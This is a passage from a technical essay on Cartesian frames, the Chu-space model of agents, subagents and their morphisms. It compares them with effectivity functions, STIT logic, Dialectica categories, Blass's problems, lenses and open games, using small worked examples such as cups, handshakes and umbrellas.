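| Go only for curry | home | curry |
| Go only for fish | fish | home |

The extra rows don't let Alice force anything new. "Go only for curry" guarantees {home, curry}, but so does staying at home. Bob can also force the same sets in both games. But as Pauly points out, if Alice likes curry best and fish least, she has good reason to prefer the third row to the first.

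Morphisms do distinguish the two games. There is a morphism from the two-row frame to the four-row frame, because the four-row frame only adds rows. A morphism in the other direction would need a crossword with four rows and two columns, in which each row is (home, home) or (fish, curry) and each column is a column of the table above. The second entry of any such column is fish or curry, so the crossword's second row must be (fish, curry). This fixes both columns, so the third row is (home, curry), which isn't allowed.

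Van Benthem and colleagues repair this case by recording a strategy's *basic power*, the exact set of outcomes it leaves open. Only the four-row game has a row whose outcomes are exactly home and curry. But frames with the same basic powers can still differ. Once we merge duplicates, one of their examples amounts to comparing the handshake frame with a frame that has two possible greetings. In the second frame, each side can shake hands, bow or hold back, and the greeting succeeds, giving w₁, if both shake hands or both bow. In both frames, some rows leave w₀ and w₁ open and one row leaves only w₀, and the same is true of the columns. But when one side shakes hands and the other bows, either could have made the greeting succeed by switching alone. Basic powers don't capture this coordination problem, which the handshake frame doesn't have.

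Their finest relation, *strategic form equivalence*, detects the difference. It pairs cells of one table with cells of another that have the same outcome. If one side switches strategy from a paired cell in either table, the same side must be able to switch in the other table so that the two new cells are also paired.

Even this relation does not distinguish matching pennies from a slightly larger frame in which the environment hides a ball under one of three cups and the agent names a cup. The world is w₀ if the agent finds the ball and w₁ if it doesn't.

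| | e₀ | e₁ | e₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | w₀ | w₁ | w₁ |
| a₁ | w₁ | w₀ | w₁ |
| a₂ | w₁ | w₁ | w₀ |

Matching pennies is the same game with two cups. In both frames, every row and every column contains both worlds. Neither side can ensure anything except W, and both sides have beta power over {w₀} and over {w₁}. To show strategic form equivalence, we pair each cell with every cell of the other frame that has the same world. From any cell, each side can reach either world by switching or staying put, so it can match any switch that the same side makes in the other frame.

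But the frames are not biextensionally equivalent, because neither has duplicate rows or columns and they have different sizes. There is also no morphism between them in either direction. We can prove this by counting the w₀s in the matrix of a supposed morphism between C, the matching pennies frame, and D, the frame with three cups.

**From C to D.** The matrix has two rows and three columns. Each row is a row of D and so contains exactly one w₀, which gives two in total. Each column is a column of C and also contains exactly one w₀, which gives three in total, a contradiction.

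For a morphism from D to C, the matrix has three rows, each a row of C, and two columns, each a column of D. Counting by rows gives three w₀s, but counting by columns gives two.

The same count rules out a morphism between any two such frames with different numbers of cups. An agent that picks a cup at random finds the ball with probability 1/2 in the frame with two cups and 1/3 in the frame with three, wherever the environment has hidden it. One can calculate these probabilities from the frames, but not from their effectivity functions.

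The relations form a scale from coarse to fine. The first three come from van Benthem and colleagues.

| Relation | What the two tables must share | A difference it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Power equivalence | the sets that each side can force | whether Alice hears what Bob is cooking |
| Strong power equivalence | the basic powers of each side | one greeting or two |
| Strategic form equivalence | cells with matching outcomes and matching switches | two cups or three |
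| Biextensional equivalence | all rows and columns, apart from duplicates | how many duplicates there are |

### Which effectivity functions come from game forms?

Van Benthem and colleagues state two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for two nonempty families of sets of worlds to be exactly the alpha powers of the agent and the environment in some two-player game. Each family must contain every superset of its members, and every member of one family must share a world with every member of the other.

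The conditions are necessary because whoever can guarantee S can also guarantee any set containing S, and because every row crosses every column. To show that they are sufficient, we can simplify Pauly's construction, which works for any number of players. The agent names a set P from its family, shows one side of a coin, and supplies a rule that picks one world from each nonempty set. The environment does the same with a set Q from its own family. If the coins match, the agent's rule picks a world from P ∩ Q, and otherwise the environment's rule does.

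An agent that names P always gets a world in P. It can't guarantee more, because the environment can name W, show the side that doesn't match, and use a rule that picks any world from P. So the agent can force exactly the sets in its family, and the same argument works for the environment. The coins are a game of matching pennies, in which neither side can force a win, so neither side controls who makes the final pick.

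By Pauly's theorem, an effectivity function for any number of players comes from a game form exactly when it is *playable*, meaning that it meets the following conditions.

- Every coalition can force W, and no coalition can force the empty set.
- A coalition that can force a set can force every superset of it.
- If two coalitions have no members in common and can force X and Y, then together they can force X ∩ Y.
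- For every set X, either X is bound to happen whatever the players do, or all the players together can force its complement.

*Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions* (Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini, 2013) shows that the theorem fails for some infinite sets of outcomes. The counterexample has one player and takes the natural numbers as outcomes. The player can force the outcome into a set exactly when the set is infinite, and the outcome is bound to lie in a set, whatever the player does, exactly when the set contains all but finitely many numbers. This function is playable, but no game form produces it, because each of the player's strategies would lead to one number n, and the player could then force the finite set {n}.

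Pauly's proof mishandles the empty coalition, which has no member who can choose a strategy. Goranko and colleagues repair the theorem by adding the condition that if all the players together can force X, they must be able to force some particular outcome in X. Every playable function on a finite set already meets this condition, so the original theorem holds for finite sets. *Beyond Ability* (2026) still gives the theorem in its original form.

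Peleg and Moulin had earlier constructed game forms for effectivity functions, but their constructions could need a number of strategies doubly exponential in the size of the function. *On effectivity functions of game forms* (Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2010) gives a construction in which the number grows only linearly. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over two-agent general concurrent game frames* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) treats the two-player case for a more general class of models.

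### STIT and choices that partition histories

**STIT**, short for "seeing to it that", is a philosophical logic of agency that Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff began to develop in the 1980s. In STIT, time is a tree that branches towards the future, and a *history* is one complete path through the tree. At each moment, an agent's choices partition the histories that pass through it. The agent sees to it that a statement is true if the statement is true in every history that belongs to the choice the agent makes. Some versions also require that the statement's truth was not inevitable.

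The two-row umbrella frame fits this picture if we treat worlds as histories. Its rows divide the four worlds into {ur, us} and {nr, ns}. If the actual world is ur, the agent sees to it that it has an umbrella, but not that it rains. Matching pennies doesn't fit, because its two rows contain the same two worlds and so don't partition them.

We can make any frame fit STIT by using finer worlds, with each pair (a, e) as its own history. The rows then partition the histories, as do the columns, and every row shares a history with every column, as STIT requires of different agents' choices. Replacing each history with the world in W that the evaluation map assigns to it gives back the original frame. A Cartesian frame is therefore like a single moment of choice in STIT, except that its worlds may be too coarse to show which choice the agent made.

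A frame also contains facts that a single agent's partition doesn't. The partition into {ur, us} and {nr, ns} doesn't determine whether the world would have been nr or ns if the agent had left its umbrella at home in ur. In the frame, ur and nr are in the same column, so the world would have been nr. To turn the partition into a frame without adding such facts, we can include a column for every way of picking one history from each choice. This gives the frame 2_S for S = {ur, us}.

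An agent can see to it that the world is in S if one of its choices lies wholly inside S, which is the same as alpha power. But STIT also describes which choice the agent makes, and Garrabrant leaves this out.

### Choosing between them

Effectivity functions are a good way to study how rules distribute power. Pauly describes a legislature with six members. Members 2, 3 and 4 form a committee that decides by majority which of two versions of a law to propose. All six members then vote on it, and member 1, the chair, breaks ties. If the proposal fails, it goes back to the committee. Members 1, 2 and 3 together can pass either version. Members 1, 4 and 5 can pass or block whatever the committee proposes, but can't decide which version it is. Members 4, 5 and 6 can't guarantee anything. A full table would be much harder to read, because it would have to cover 32,768 combinations of strategies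 even if each member always votes the same way in the same situation.

Garrabrant and colleagues contrast their approach to groups with Arrow's theorem, a result in social choice theory that concerns the preferences of a group's members rather than the group's options. The contrast doesn't extend to effectivity functions, which also come from social choice theory but describe what groups can do without mentioning preferences. Unlike effectivity functions, frames have morphisms and keep the columns, which show how the result of each option depends on what everyone else does.

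Predicting what people will do requires a game form with preferences, and an extensive form if the prediction depends on whether a threat is credible. STIT is the natural framework for deciding who was responsible for an outcome, because it evaluates the choice an agent made and the alternatives open to it at the time.

Frames are most useful for comparing an agent's situation with another agent's, or with its own at a different time or level of description. They are less convenient when several parties have aims of their own, because a frame puts everyone except the agent into a single environment. A game form is then a better starting point because it keeps the players separate, and one can derive a frame from it for any coalition.

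## Why category theory was chosen, and what it costs

Reading a single frame doesn't require category theory. Garrabrant and colleagues call a frame a generalised decision matrix, and count the morphisms between frames among the theory's novel strengths. Many of the questions they care about involve more than one frame, such as whether rational people can form an irrational group. Philosophers have approached this question by asking whether learning strategies that succeed in isolation also succeed in a group, and they count the group as rational if all its members succeed. This approach gives the group no options of its own, so one can't ask whether it maximises expected utility. If the group has its own frame, the same standard can apply to the group and to each member, but the theory then has to explain how their frames are related.

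*Cartesian Frames* focuses most on the relation between an agent and its *subagent*. This relation is also the best test of whether category theory is worth the trouble, because the paper defines it three times, once without a matrix.

### Three definitions of a subagent

Garrabrant wants "subagent" to cover two relationships. A football player is a subagent of the team, and an agent that has promised not to do something is a subagent of the agent it was before the promise. Requiring the subagent's options to be a subset of the original agent's doesn't reliably capture the second relationship, because the result depends on how the options are labeled. Garrabrant and colleagues label the driver's roads with a's when she knows of two and with b's when she knows of three, so the two sets have no members in common. The requirement also fails for the football player, whose options are different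 from the team's.

Definitions by morphisms don't depend on names. Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be frames over W. C is a **subagent** of D, written C ◁ D, if it meets any one of these conditions:

- **Categorical definition.** Every morphism φ from C to ⊥ factors through D. That is, there are morphisms φ₀ from C to D and φ₁ from D to ⊥ with φ = φ₁ ∘ φ₀.
- **Covering definition.** For every e in E, there is a morphism (g, h) from C to D and an f in F with h(f) = e.
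- **Currying definition.** There is a frame Z over B such that C ≃ D°(Z).

The "worlds" of Z are the options of D's agent. The theory also uses the functor D° to add detail to coarse worlds. If Z = (X, Y, ◇), then D°(Z) has agent options X and environment options Y × F, and x and (y, f) lead to the world (x ◇ y) ⋆ f. Garrabrant describes Z as a game that C's agent plays, in which the stakes are what D's agent does. He picked the categorical definition for its elegance, the covering definition for its ease of use, and the currying definition because it is easiest to understand in terms of agency.

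In Shah's example, Alice and Bob are a team, and each can press a button. The world is P if at least one of them presses it and N if neither does. The team's frame D has two rows, P and N, and one column. In Alice's frame C, Bob is part of the environment.

| | Bob presses | Bob doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses | P | P |
| Alice doesn't press | P | N |

For the currying definition, let Z be this table, with P and N now standing for the team's options. The team's environment has only one option, so D°(Z) is Alice's frame.

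The covering definition needs two morphisms here. One sends both of Alice's options to P and covers the column in which Bob presses. The other sends pressing to P and not pressing to N, and covers the column in which Bob doesn't press. No single morphism covers both columns, because D has only one column for h to map from. The button example therefore shows that requiring one morphism with h surjective is stricter than the covering definition, although Garrabrant and colleagues say the two are equivalent.

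In the driver's case, one morphism is enough. Let C be her frame with two roads and D her frame with three. The obvious morphism from C to D sends each kind of weather to itself, so it covers every column of C. To check the categorical definition, take the morphism from C to ⊥ that corresponds to rain, which sends the seaside road to 1 and the highway to 5. D's rain morphism sends these roads to the same numbers and the countryside road to 6, so composing it with the obvious morphism gives C's rain morphism. Cloud and sun work in the same way. For the currying definition, Z can have a single column that sends each of the two roads in C to itself. D°(Z) is then D without its bottom row. D is not a subagent of C, because there is no morphism from D to C.

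### Why the definitions agree

The categorical and covering definitions are nearly the same statement, because each morphism from a frame to ⊥ corresponds to a column of that frame. Composing a morphism (g, h) from C to D with the morphism from D to ⊥ for a column f gives the morphism from C to ⊥ for the column h(f). So the morphism for a column e of C factors through D exactly when some morphism (g, h) from C to D has h(f) = e for some column f of D.

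To get from the covering definition to the currying definition, let Z have a row for each option a of C's agent and a column for each morphism (g, h) from C to D, with g(a) in each cell. The driver has two such morphisms, so her Z has two columns:

| | Obvious | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Seaside | seaside | highway |
| Highway | highway | highway |

In D°(Z), the option a and the environment option ((g, h), f) give the world g(a) ⋆ f, which equals a · h(f), so the column for ((g, h), f) is a copy of C's column h(f). By the covering definition, every column of C appears at least once, so C and D°(Z) differ only in how many times each column appears. The driver's D°(Z) has six columns, and collapse reduces them to her original three.

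Conversely, suppose C ≃ D°(Z). For each y, there is a morphism from D°(Z) to D that sends x to x ◇ y and sends f back to (y, f). These morphisms cover every column of D°(Z), so D°(Z) is a subagent of D. But C is only equivalent to D°(Z), so mapping a column e of C to D°(Z) and back may give a duplicate of e. The 2021 proof doesn't account for this, because it compares only the forward functions of two morphisms into ⊥, which are identical for duplicate columns. Garrabrant's earlier proof fixes this by changing h so that f goes to e instead of to its duplicate, which leaves every world unchanged.

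Some results are much easier to prove in one form than in another. To see that a subagent of a subagent is a subagent, suppose C₀ ◁ C₁ and C₁ ◁ C₂. Any morphism from C₀ to ⊥ factors through C₁, and the second half of it, from C₁ to ⊥, factors through C₂, so the original morphism also factors through C₂. Since equivalent frames are subagents of each other, this also shows that replacing a frame with an equivalent one preserves its subagent relations.

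A reader with a background in category theory pointed out that the field already has a notion of *subobject*. In Chu(W), a subobject is given by a morphism with g injective and h surjective. Every subobject is a subagent, because this morphism alone covers all the columns. But Alice is not a subobject of her team. The frame with a black and a blue umbrella is equivalent to the two-row umbrella frame but is not a subobject of it, because no function from three rows to two is injective. The standard definition doesn't depend on how rows and columns are named, but it does depend on how many duplicates there are, so it doesn't suit a theory that works up to equivalence.

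### Commitments and teams

In *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, Garrabrant names the two relationships he started from. *Additive* subagents have fewer options, like an agent that has made a commitment, and *multiplicative* subagents have less refined options, like a member of a team.

Additive and multiplicative subagents both have categorical definitions. For an additive subagent, every morphism from C to ⊥ must factor through a single morphism from C to D, up to homotopy. The driver with two roads meets this condition, but Alice doesn't. For a multiplicative subagent, every morphism from 1 to D must also factor through C, so each of the team's options must result from something the member can do, given suitable teammates. Alice meets this condition because the team gets P if she presses and N if neither she nor Bob does. The driver doesn't, because no morphism sends either of her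 two roads to the countryside.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that C is a subagent of D exactly when there is a frame K such that C is a multiplicative subagent of K and K is an additive subagent of D. We can find K by keeping only the options of D that occur in Z. Suppose Alice and Bob's team could also smash the button, but no combination of their choices leads to this. K is the team after it has given up that option. Moving Bob's choice from K's agent to its environment then gives Alice's frame.

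Garrabrant thinks commitment and membership are best seen as special cases of one concept, partly because the categorical definition is simple. The theorem is better support for this view, because it shows that the definition covers only combinations of the two. But someone who thinks they are two concepts can also accept the theorem, and say that the simple definition describes what we get by chaining them together.

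The general relation also has a property that few people would expect of subagents. Suppose Alice leads a team that will order either cake or pie, and she can let Bob decide.

| | Bob wants cake | Bob wants pie |
|---|---|---|
| Order cake | cake | cake |
| Order pie | pie | pie |
| Let Bob decide | cake | pie |

The team's frame has two rows, cake and pie, and one column. Alice is a subagent of the team, as one of its members. But if she commits to not delegating, she loses the bottom row, and her two columns become identical. The remaining frame is equivalent to the team's, so the team is also a subagent of Alice, even though her original frame is not equivalent to the team's. Garrabrant compares Bob to a random bit that the environment can't see. He conjectured that finite frames are subagents of each other only when they differ by something like adding or deleting mixed strategies, and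 he found exceptions among infinite frames.

### Operations that come with their laws

Adopting Chu spaces also gave Garrabrant operations that mathematicians had studied for decades. In *multiplicative operations on cartesian frames*, he introduces the tensor with the example of an AI supervisor that can take over both a mining robot and a drilling robot. He then works out informally what the environment of a team made up of Alice and Bob should be. We can start from Alice's frame, C, and move Bob's choices from her environment to the team, or start from Bob's frame, D, and do the same with Alice's choices. Both methods must give the same world, which is the condition for a morphism from C to D*, as in Chu's definition.

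One law that comes with the operations is distributivity:

(C₀ ⊕ C₁) ⊗ D ≅ (C₀ ⊗ D) ⊕ (C₁ ⊗ D).

For example, if Rebecca can choose between chess and lunch, a team of her and Tom can choose between being a chess team and being a lunch team. The agent options on both sides match, since each pairs one of Tom's options with an option from one of Rebecca's two lists. An environment option on the left is a morphism from C₀ ⊕ C₁ to D*. On the right, it is a pair of morphisms to D*, one from C₀ and one from C₁. These correspond one to one because ⊕ is the coproduct. To prove this by listing the columns, one would first have to find the morphisms, and even deciding whether any exist is NP-complete.

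Because of the same difficulty, it is useful to define equivalence by morphisms as well as by crossing out duplicates. Morphisms make it easy to prove that tensors respect equivalence. Suppose C₀ ≃ C₁, with g taking C₀'s options to C₁ and g′ bringing them back. In the tensors with D, the option (a, b) goes to (g(a), b) and returns as (g′(g(a)), b). Since g′(g(a)) is a duplicate of a, the returned option leads to the same world as (a, b) in every column, whatever the columns are.

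Garrabrant doesn't always use existing results from category theory. He proves by hand that the tensor is associative, using a separate three-agent frame whose environment options are triples of functions, although the general theory of the Chu construction already implies this. He says he left out the connections to wider category theory because his time and familiarity with the subject are limited. A reader noticed that the proof relies on an unstated lemma, that isomorphic frames have isomorphic tensors, while the post proves only the corresponding result for equivalence. In category theory, the lemma follows immediately because the tensor is a functor and functors preserve isomorphisms.

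The operations borrowed from Chu spaces also don't fit agents perfectly, because ⅋ has few uses and the tensor can include environments that make no sense for the team.

### How much can one say with matrices?

Garrabrant and colleagues keep most of the category theory in an appendix, but their main text still defines subagents by morphisms. They could have used grids instead. Each morphism from C to D gives a grid whose columns are all columns of C and whose rows are all rows of D, and C is a subagent of D exactly when every column of C appears in at least one such grid. This definition requires neither arrows nor ⊥, and it still works when there are duplicate columns.

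Readers of the posts made similar translations. One asked whether 1_S is a subagent of C exactly when C's agent can ensure S and every world in S can result from an option that ensures S. The reply confirmed this by composing arrows, then restated the condition in terms of the matrix. After every row that isn't wholly in S is deleted, the remaining rows must together contain all of S. In the two-row umbrella frame, {ur, us} meets this condition. The set {ur, us, nr} is ensurable but fails, because deleting the bottom row also deletes nr.

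Shah tests foundational theories by asking whether he can explain their key results without esoteric notation. He thought Cartesian frames did very well on this test. He skipped most of the proofs but could still reconstruct convincing arguments for many of the theorems. But he found the general definition of a subagent so unintuitive that he left it out of his summary. Ben Pace, who reviewed *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, says the mathematics meant nothing to him the first few times, until he had seen some examples. He came to value the idea of measuring agency by the facts an agent can force to be true.

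The examples seem to have conveyed Garrabrant's new perspective to these two readers better than the categories did, and he would probably not mind. He writes in the same post that the perspective matters more to him than the mathematics that captures it, and that he is sharing the mathematics to see whether it communicates the perspective. Even so, he thinks someone more proficient could rewrite the theory from the ground up and make it much better, and he and his co-authors hope to develop a purely categorical version.

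### Strength and empty frames

Comparing agents' strength by morphisms doesn't distinguish having more options from facing fewer environments, so the handshake frame ties with the frame whose single cell is w₀. Subagency breaks the tie. The single-cell frame is a subagent of the handshake frame, since an agent that commits to holding back always gets w₀. The handshake frame is not a subagent of the single-cell frame, because it contains w₁ and a subagent's frame can't contain a world that the larger agent's frame lacks.

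Garrabrant and colleagues compare environments separately, calling C a *sub-environment* of D if D* is a subagent of C*. The student who doesn't know whether her teacher is demanding isn't a subagent of the student who knows that the teacher is, because the better-informed student's frame contains no A. But her frame is a sub-environment of the better-informed student's, which has the same columns minus the typical teacher's.

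Frames without rows or columns still behave strangely. ⊤'s agent counts as the strongest of all, yet ⊤ is also a subagent of every frame, because the covering definition sets a condition only for each column and ⊤ has none. Null has no columns either, so ⊤ and null are subagents of each other. Garrabrant observes that they aren't equivalent, but says this is because there is no morphism from null to ⊤. That morphism does exist, and the missing one is from ⊤ to null.

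He made a similar slip in the comments on *multiplicative operations on cartesian frames*. A reader had guessed that whenever C is a subagent of D, there is a morphism

from C ⊸ ⊥ to (C ⊸ D) ⊗ (D ⊸ ⊥).

Garrabrant offered C = ⊤ and D = null as a counterexample. Then C ⊸ ⊥ is 0, which is initial and so has a morphism to every frame.

The guess is still false, as a commitment in matching pennies shows. Let D be the matching-pennies frame, and let C be the same frame after the agent has committed to its top row, (w₀, w₁). C ⊸ ⊥ is the dual of C, with rows w₀ and w₁ and one column, so its agent can ensure {w₀}. There are two morphisms from C to D, one for each row of D, and C ⊸ D is matching pennies again. D ⊸ ⊥ is also matching pennies, and so is the tensor of C ⊸ D and D ⊸ ⊥ after collapse. The agent of matching pennies can't ensure {w₀}. Since morphisms preserve ensurability, there is no morphism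 from C ⊸ ⊥ to this tensor.

Another reader wanted a single place to look up 0, 1, null, ⊤ and ⊥. Someone who had helped review the drafts had made a private chart of mnemonics, with emojis, to tell the small frames and the operations apart, and then compiled *cartesian frames definitions* for everyone else.

### Checking the theory by computer

A computer proof checker requires every lemma to be stated and every empty case to be handled formally. One reader set out to formalise Garrabrant's results in higher-order logic (HOL), which several proof checkers use, and found that the category of frames was too big. The formalisation required the objects of a category to form a set, but an agent's options can be anything, including morphisms between other frames, as in C ⊸ D.

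The obstacle comes from Cantor's theorem, not from HOL. Suppose a set U contained every frame whose options are members of U. For each subset S of U, it would contain a frame with S as its set of agent options. U would then have at least as many members as it has subsets, which the theorem rules out.

The reader expected everything to work for finite frames, and asked whether restricting the theory to them would lose much. Garrabrant thought not, since he had mostly been imagining finite cases himself. The restriction solves the problem because an infinite set has no more finite subsets than it has members. W must then be finite too, or the theory loses 1 and ⊥, which have an option for every world. Garrabrant saw one reason to want infinite frames later. If the theory grows to include game theory, an agent may be able to choose its options at random, and even an agent with two options has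 infinitely many mixed strategies. He suspected that such a theory would also need to assume some continuity, and perhaps compactness, which lets infinite sets behave in some ways like finite ones.

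## Other categorical descriptions of two-way interaction

A morphism of Cartesian frames pairs a forward map on agent options with a backward map on environment options, and both must lead to exactly the same world. Several other theories pair a forward map with a backward one but weaken this requirement or let one of the maps use more information.

### Dialectica categories

Valeria de Paiva developed Dialectica categories in the late 1980s from a method that the logician Kurt Gödel had published in the journal *Dialectica* to prove the consistency of arithmetic. In *Dialectica and Chu Constructions* (2007), de Paiva compares them with Chu spaces over {0, 1}. The objects are the same. A morphism from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) still consists of functions g: A → B and h: F → E, but an inequality replaces the adjointness condition:

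a · h(f) ≤ g(a) ⋆ f for all a in A and f in F.

If 1 means that the agent succeeds, then g(a) must succeed against f whenever a succeeds against h(f). Every Chu morphism meets this condition, and so do many other pairs of maps.

Suppose an agent guesses which cup hides a ball, and the outcome is 1 if the guess is right. There is no Chu morphism in either direction between the two-cup and three-cup frames, but there is a Dialectica morphism from the three-cup frame to the two-cup frame. It consists of a map g that sends a₀ to a₀ and both a₁ and a₂ to a₁, and a map h that sends e₀ to e₀ and e₁ to e₁.

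| Option with three cups | Expected result, e₀ | Expected result, e₁ | Actual result, e₀ | Actual result, e₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The results differ only in the last row, where the agent sometimes finds a ball that it expected to miss.

There is no Dialectica morphism from two cups to three. The map h would have to send two of the three hiding places to the same column e. The option that finds the ball in e would have to map to a single option that finds it in both places. So the agent with two cups counts as strictly stronger, as expected in a guessing game.

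This ranking requires an order on the worlds, which W lacks. A modeller could supply one by choosing a goal and assigning 1 to the worlds that meet it, but the ranking then depends on the goal. If the agent would rather miss the ball, the morphism goes from two cups to three instead. De Paiva points out that the Chu construction ignores any order on the values, while the Dialectica construction requires one.

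Dialectica morphisms also preserve less than Chu morphisms do. One goes from a frame whose single cell is 0 to a frame whose single cell is 1, although only the first agent can ensure {0}. They suit questions about simulation, where a second system only has to do at least as much as the first. De Paiva and her co-authors used them this way for Petri nets, a model of concurrent processes. Under Dialectica morphisms, the handshake frame and the single cell w₀ remain tied, because the Chu morphisms that tie them are Dialectica morphisms too.

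The dual also changes. Transposing both matrices reverses the inequality, so de Paiva also swaps 0 and 1. The environment then succeeds exactly when the agent fails, which describes an opponent better than an indifferent environment such as the weather.

In Garrabrant's tensor, each column is a pair of maps that lead to the same world for every pair of options. De Paiva's tensor has a column for every pair of functions, one from A to F and one from B to E, and a cell contains 1 only if both agents succeed. Two matching-pennies frames therefore have a tensor with 16 columns instead of two. De Paiva's tensor is never empty if both environments have options, but it no longer requires the two agents to share a world, which is a serious loss in a theory of teams because one agent can succeed while the other fails.

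De Paiva proves that the inclusion of Chu spaces over {0, 1} in the Dialectica category preserves sums and products exactly, and respects the tensor in one direction. For any set of values, Shulman (2017), in *The 2-Dialectica Construction*, observes that an equation is an inequality for the order in which each value is comparable only to itself. With that order, the Chu and Dialectica constructions have the same objects and morphisms but different tensors. *The 2-Chu-Dialectica construction and the polycategory of multivariable adjunctions* derives both from a more general construction. In both, a morphism from C ⊗ D to a third frame K = (P, Q, ⋄) amounts to the same three functions k, l and m. The Chu construction requires a · m(b, q), b ⋆ l(a, q) and k(a, b) ⋄ q to be equal, while the Dialectica construction combines the first two and requires the result to be at most the third.

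### When the backward map sees the agent's option

De Paiva's original Dialectica category is closer to Gödel's method. Its backward map goes from A × F to E, so the column that C's agent faces can depend on the option it picks. This allows a morphism from two cups to three. Let h(a, f) be the column where the ball is under the cup that a doesn't name. The agent with two cups then never succeeds, so the inequality holds for any g.

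*Dialectica Categories over Heyting Algebras* (Bloomfield, Jipsen and de Paiva, 2026) shows that all frames over {0, 1} fall into four classes if we treat two frames as equivalent when there are morphisms both ways. Two of the classes cover frames with an empty set of options. For all other frames, the class depends only on whether some row consists entirely of 1s, which means that the agent can ensure success. If no row does, then for each row we can pick a column where that row has a 0, and these columns define a morphism to the single cell 0. Making all these picks at once can require the axiom of choice, and Bloomfield and colleagues prove that the four-class result is equivalent to that axiom. The result fails if h takes only f as input, because each number of cups then gives a different class.

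One can make the same change to Cartesian frames by letting h depend on a as well as f while keeping the equation, so that g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(a, f). For finite frames, such maps from C to D exist exactly when D's agent can ensure everything that C's agent can. In ordinary morphisms h can't depend on a, so they carry more information than lists of ensurable sets but are hard to find.

### Questions and answers

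In *Questions and Answers*, the set theorist Andreas Blass reads the same matrices as problems, with columns as questions, rows as answers, and a 1 wherever the answer is correct. For example, a question might be a network, and an answer might assign one of three colours to each point. The answer is correct if no two linked points have the same colour. The morphisms are de Paiva's, with h depending only on f. They turn questions about the second problem into questions about the first, and answers to the first into answers to the second. Blass calls the similarity to Chu's construction strong but superficial, because the tensors and internal homs are entirely different.

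Blass defines the *norm* of a problem as the size of the smallest set of answers that includes a correct one for every question. If there is a morphism from C to D, then C's norm is at least D's. The frame with n cups has norm n, which gives another proof that there is no morphism from the two-cup frame to the three-cup frame. Set theorists use norms to compare infinite sizes. In one of their problems, questions and answers are functions on the natural numbers, and an answer is correct if it eventually stays at or above the question.

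Most proofs that one such size is at most another construct a morphism. But Blass reports that his student Olga Yiparaki showed that, under the continuum hypothesis, morphisms exist in both directions between any two of these problems. He therefore suggests requiring maps that one can describe explicitly, since the mere existence of a morphism may reveal very little.

Blass also considers letting the forward map take the original question as an input, which is natural when solving problems. For an agent, this would reveal the environment's choice. Two cups would again have a morphism to three, because g could output the cup with the ball. In a Cartesian frame, an agent that knows where the ball is must have extra rows for its policies.

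He also defines a sequential combination, in which the second question can depend on the first answer. Suppose the environment hides a ball under one of two cups, sees the agent's guess, and hides it again. The agent can make four pairs of guesses. The environment has two hiding places for the first round and 2² = 4 ways to choose the second based on the agent's first guess, so the table has eight columns. If it had to fix both hiding places in advance, there would be only four. The eight-column table can be written as a frame, but Garrabrant's operations can't build it from the two rounds because W has no rule for combining two results into one.

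### Lenses and open games

Database researchers introduced *lenses* to keep a record consistent with a partial view of it. A lens from (X, S) to (Y, R) has a forward map from X to Y and a backward map from X × R to S. In an address book, the forward map might read the postcode from an entry, and the backward map might take the old entry and a new postcode and return the updated entry. The backward map uses the old entry because the postcode doesn't contain the street.

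A lens consists of the same two maps as a morphism in de Paiva's original Dialectica category, but without the inequality. *An excursion into Dialectica and Differentiation* (2024) finds that a known link between Dialectica categories and differentiation does not depend on the inequality, so it also holds for lenses. *On a fibrational construction for optics, lenses, and Dialectica categories* (2024) obtains lenses by applying a construction once and Dialectica morphisms by applying it twice. A morphism of frames also gives a lens, whose backward map ignores the agent's option, but this lens omits both frames' evaluation maps and so does not involve possible worlds.

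Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional Game Theory*, use lenses to build games from smaller parts. An **open game** from (X, S) to (Y, R) has four components:

- a set Σ of strategies;
- a *play* function from Σ × X to Y, which turns an observation into a move;
- a *coplay* function from Σ × X × R to S, which passes a result back to whatever came before;
- a best-response relation on Σ for each *context*, which consists of an observation x and a function k from Y to R that gives the result of each move.

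Each strategy therefore gives a lens. The function k resembles a column of a frame because it specifies a result for every move, including those the player doesn't make.

In an open game, the strategies for a decision are all the functions from observations to moves. In the ultimatum game with two possible offers, these are the four rows of the responder's frame. Composing the two decisions also determines the proposer's function k, which gives the proposer's payoff for each offer. If the responder accepts only the equal offer, an equal offer pays the proposer $5 and an unequal one pays nothing. If the responder always accepts, the unequal offer pays $9 instead. The modeller of an open game states at the start that the responder sees the offer, whereas Garrabrant has to infer this from the finished table.

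Open games also specify how players choose, which Cartesian frames do not. Ghani and colleagues allow best-response relations that don't maximise anything, because a group of maximisers may not act like a single maximiser. For example, in the prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by defecting, but a single agent controlling both would cooperate.

Open games lack the symmetry of frames because results flow back only from later moves to earlier ones. According to *Towards Functorial Language-Games* (2018), the only open games with duals are those that just apply an ordinary function and so involve no choice. The simplest category of open games also equates the prisoner's dilemma with a game in which one player picks from four options, one of which is best, because both have four strategy profiles and the same pattern of best responses. Ghani and colleagues work with this category but note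 that a more complicated structure, which keeps the maps between strategy sets, would distinguish the two games.

There seems to be no proved translation between open games and Cartesian frames. An evaluation map from A × E to W has the form of a play function, with E as the observations and W as the moves, but the player would then observe the whole column, and the best responses would still be missing. The morphisms also differ, because a frame is an object, whereas an open game is an arrow that can be composed with another. *Morphisms of open games* (Hedges, 2017) therefore uses lenses to define a second kind of arrow for comparing open games.

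Later work has mostly added structure that frames lack. Capucci's *Diegetic representation of feedback in open games* (2022) describes a version of open games in which coplay also returns a reward to the player. *A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* (2025) adds approximate equilibria, which require a measure of the distance between two results. For complete games, *Category of strategic games and presheaf corresponding to solution concepts* (2026) uses two forward maps, one on players and one on strategy profiles, and notes that researchers have proposed several categories of games without settling on one.

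*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) describes an AI agent's interface by listing its possible outputs, each with its own set of possible inputs, whereas every row of a Cartesian frame has the same columns. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) proposes representing an interaction as a triple of a world, an agent and an environment, much like one cell of a Cartesian frame. It leaves the connection to lens-based theories for future work.

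### Armstrong's generalised models

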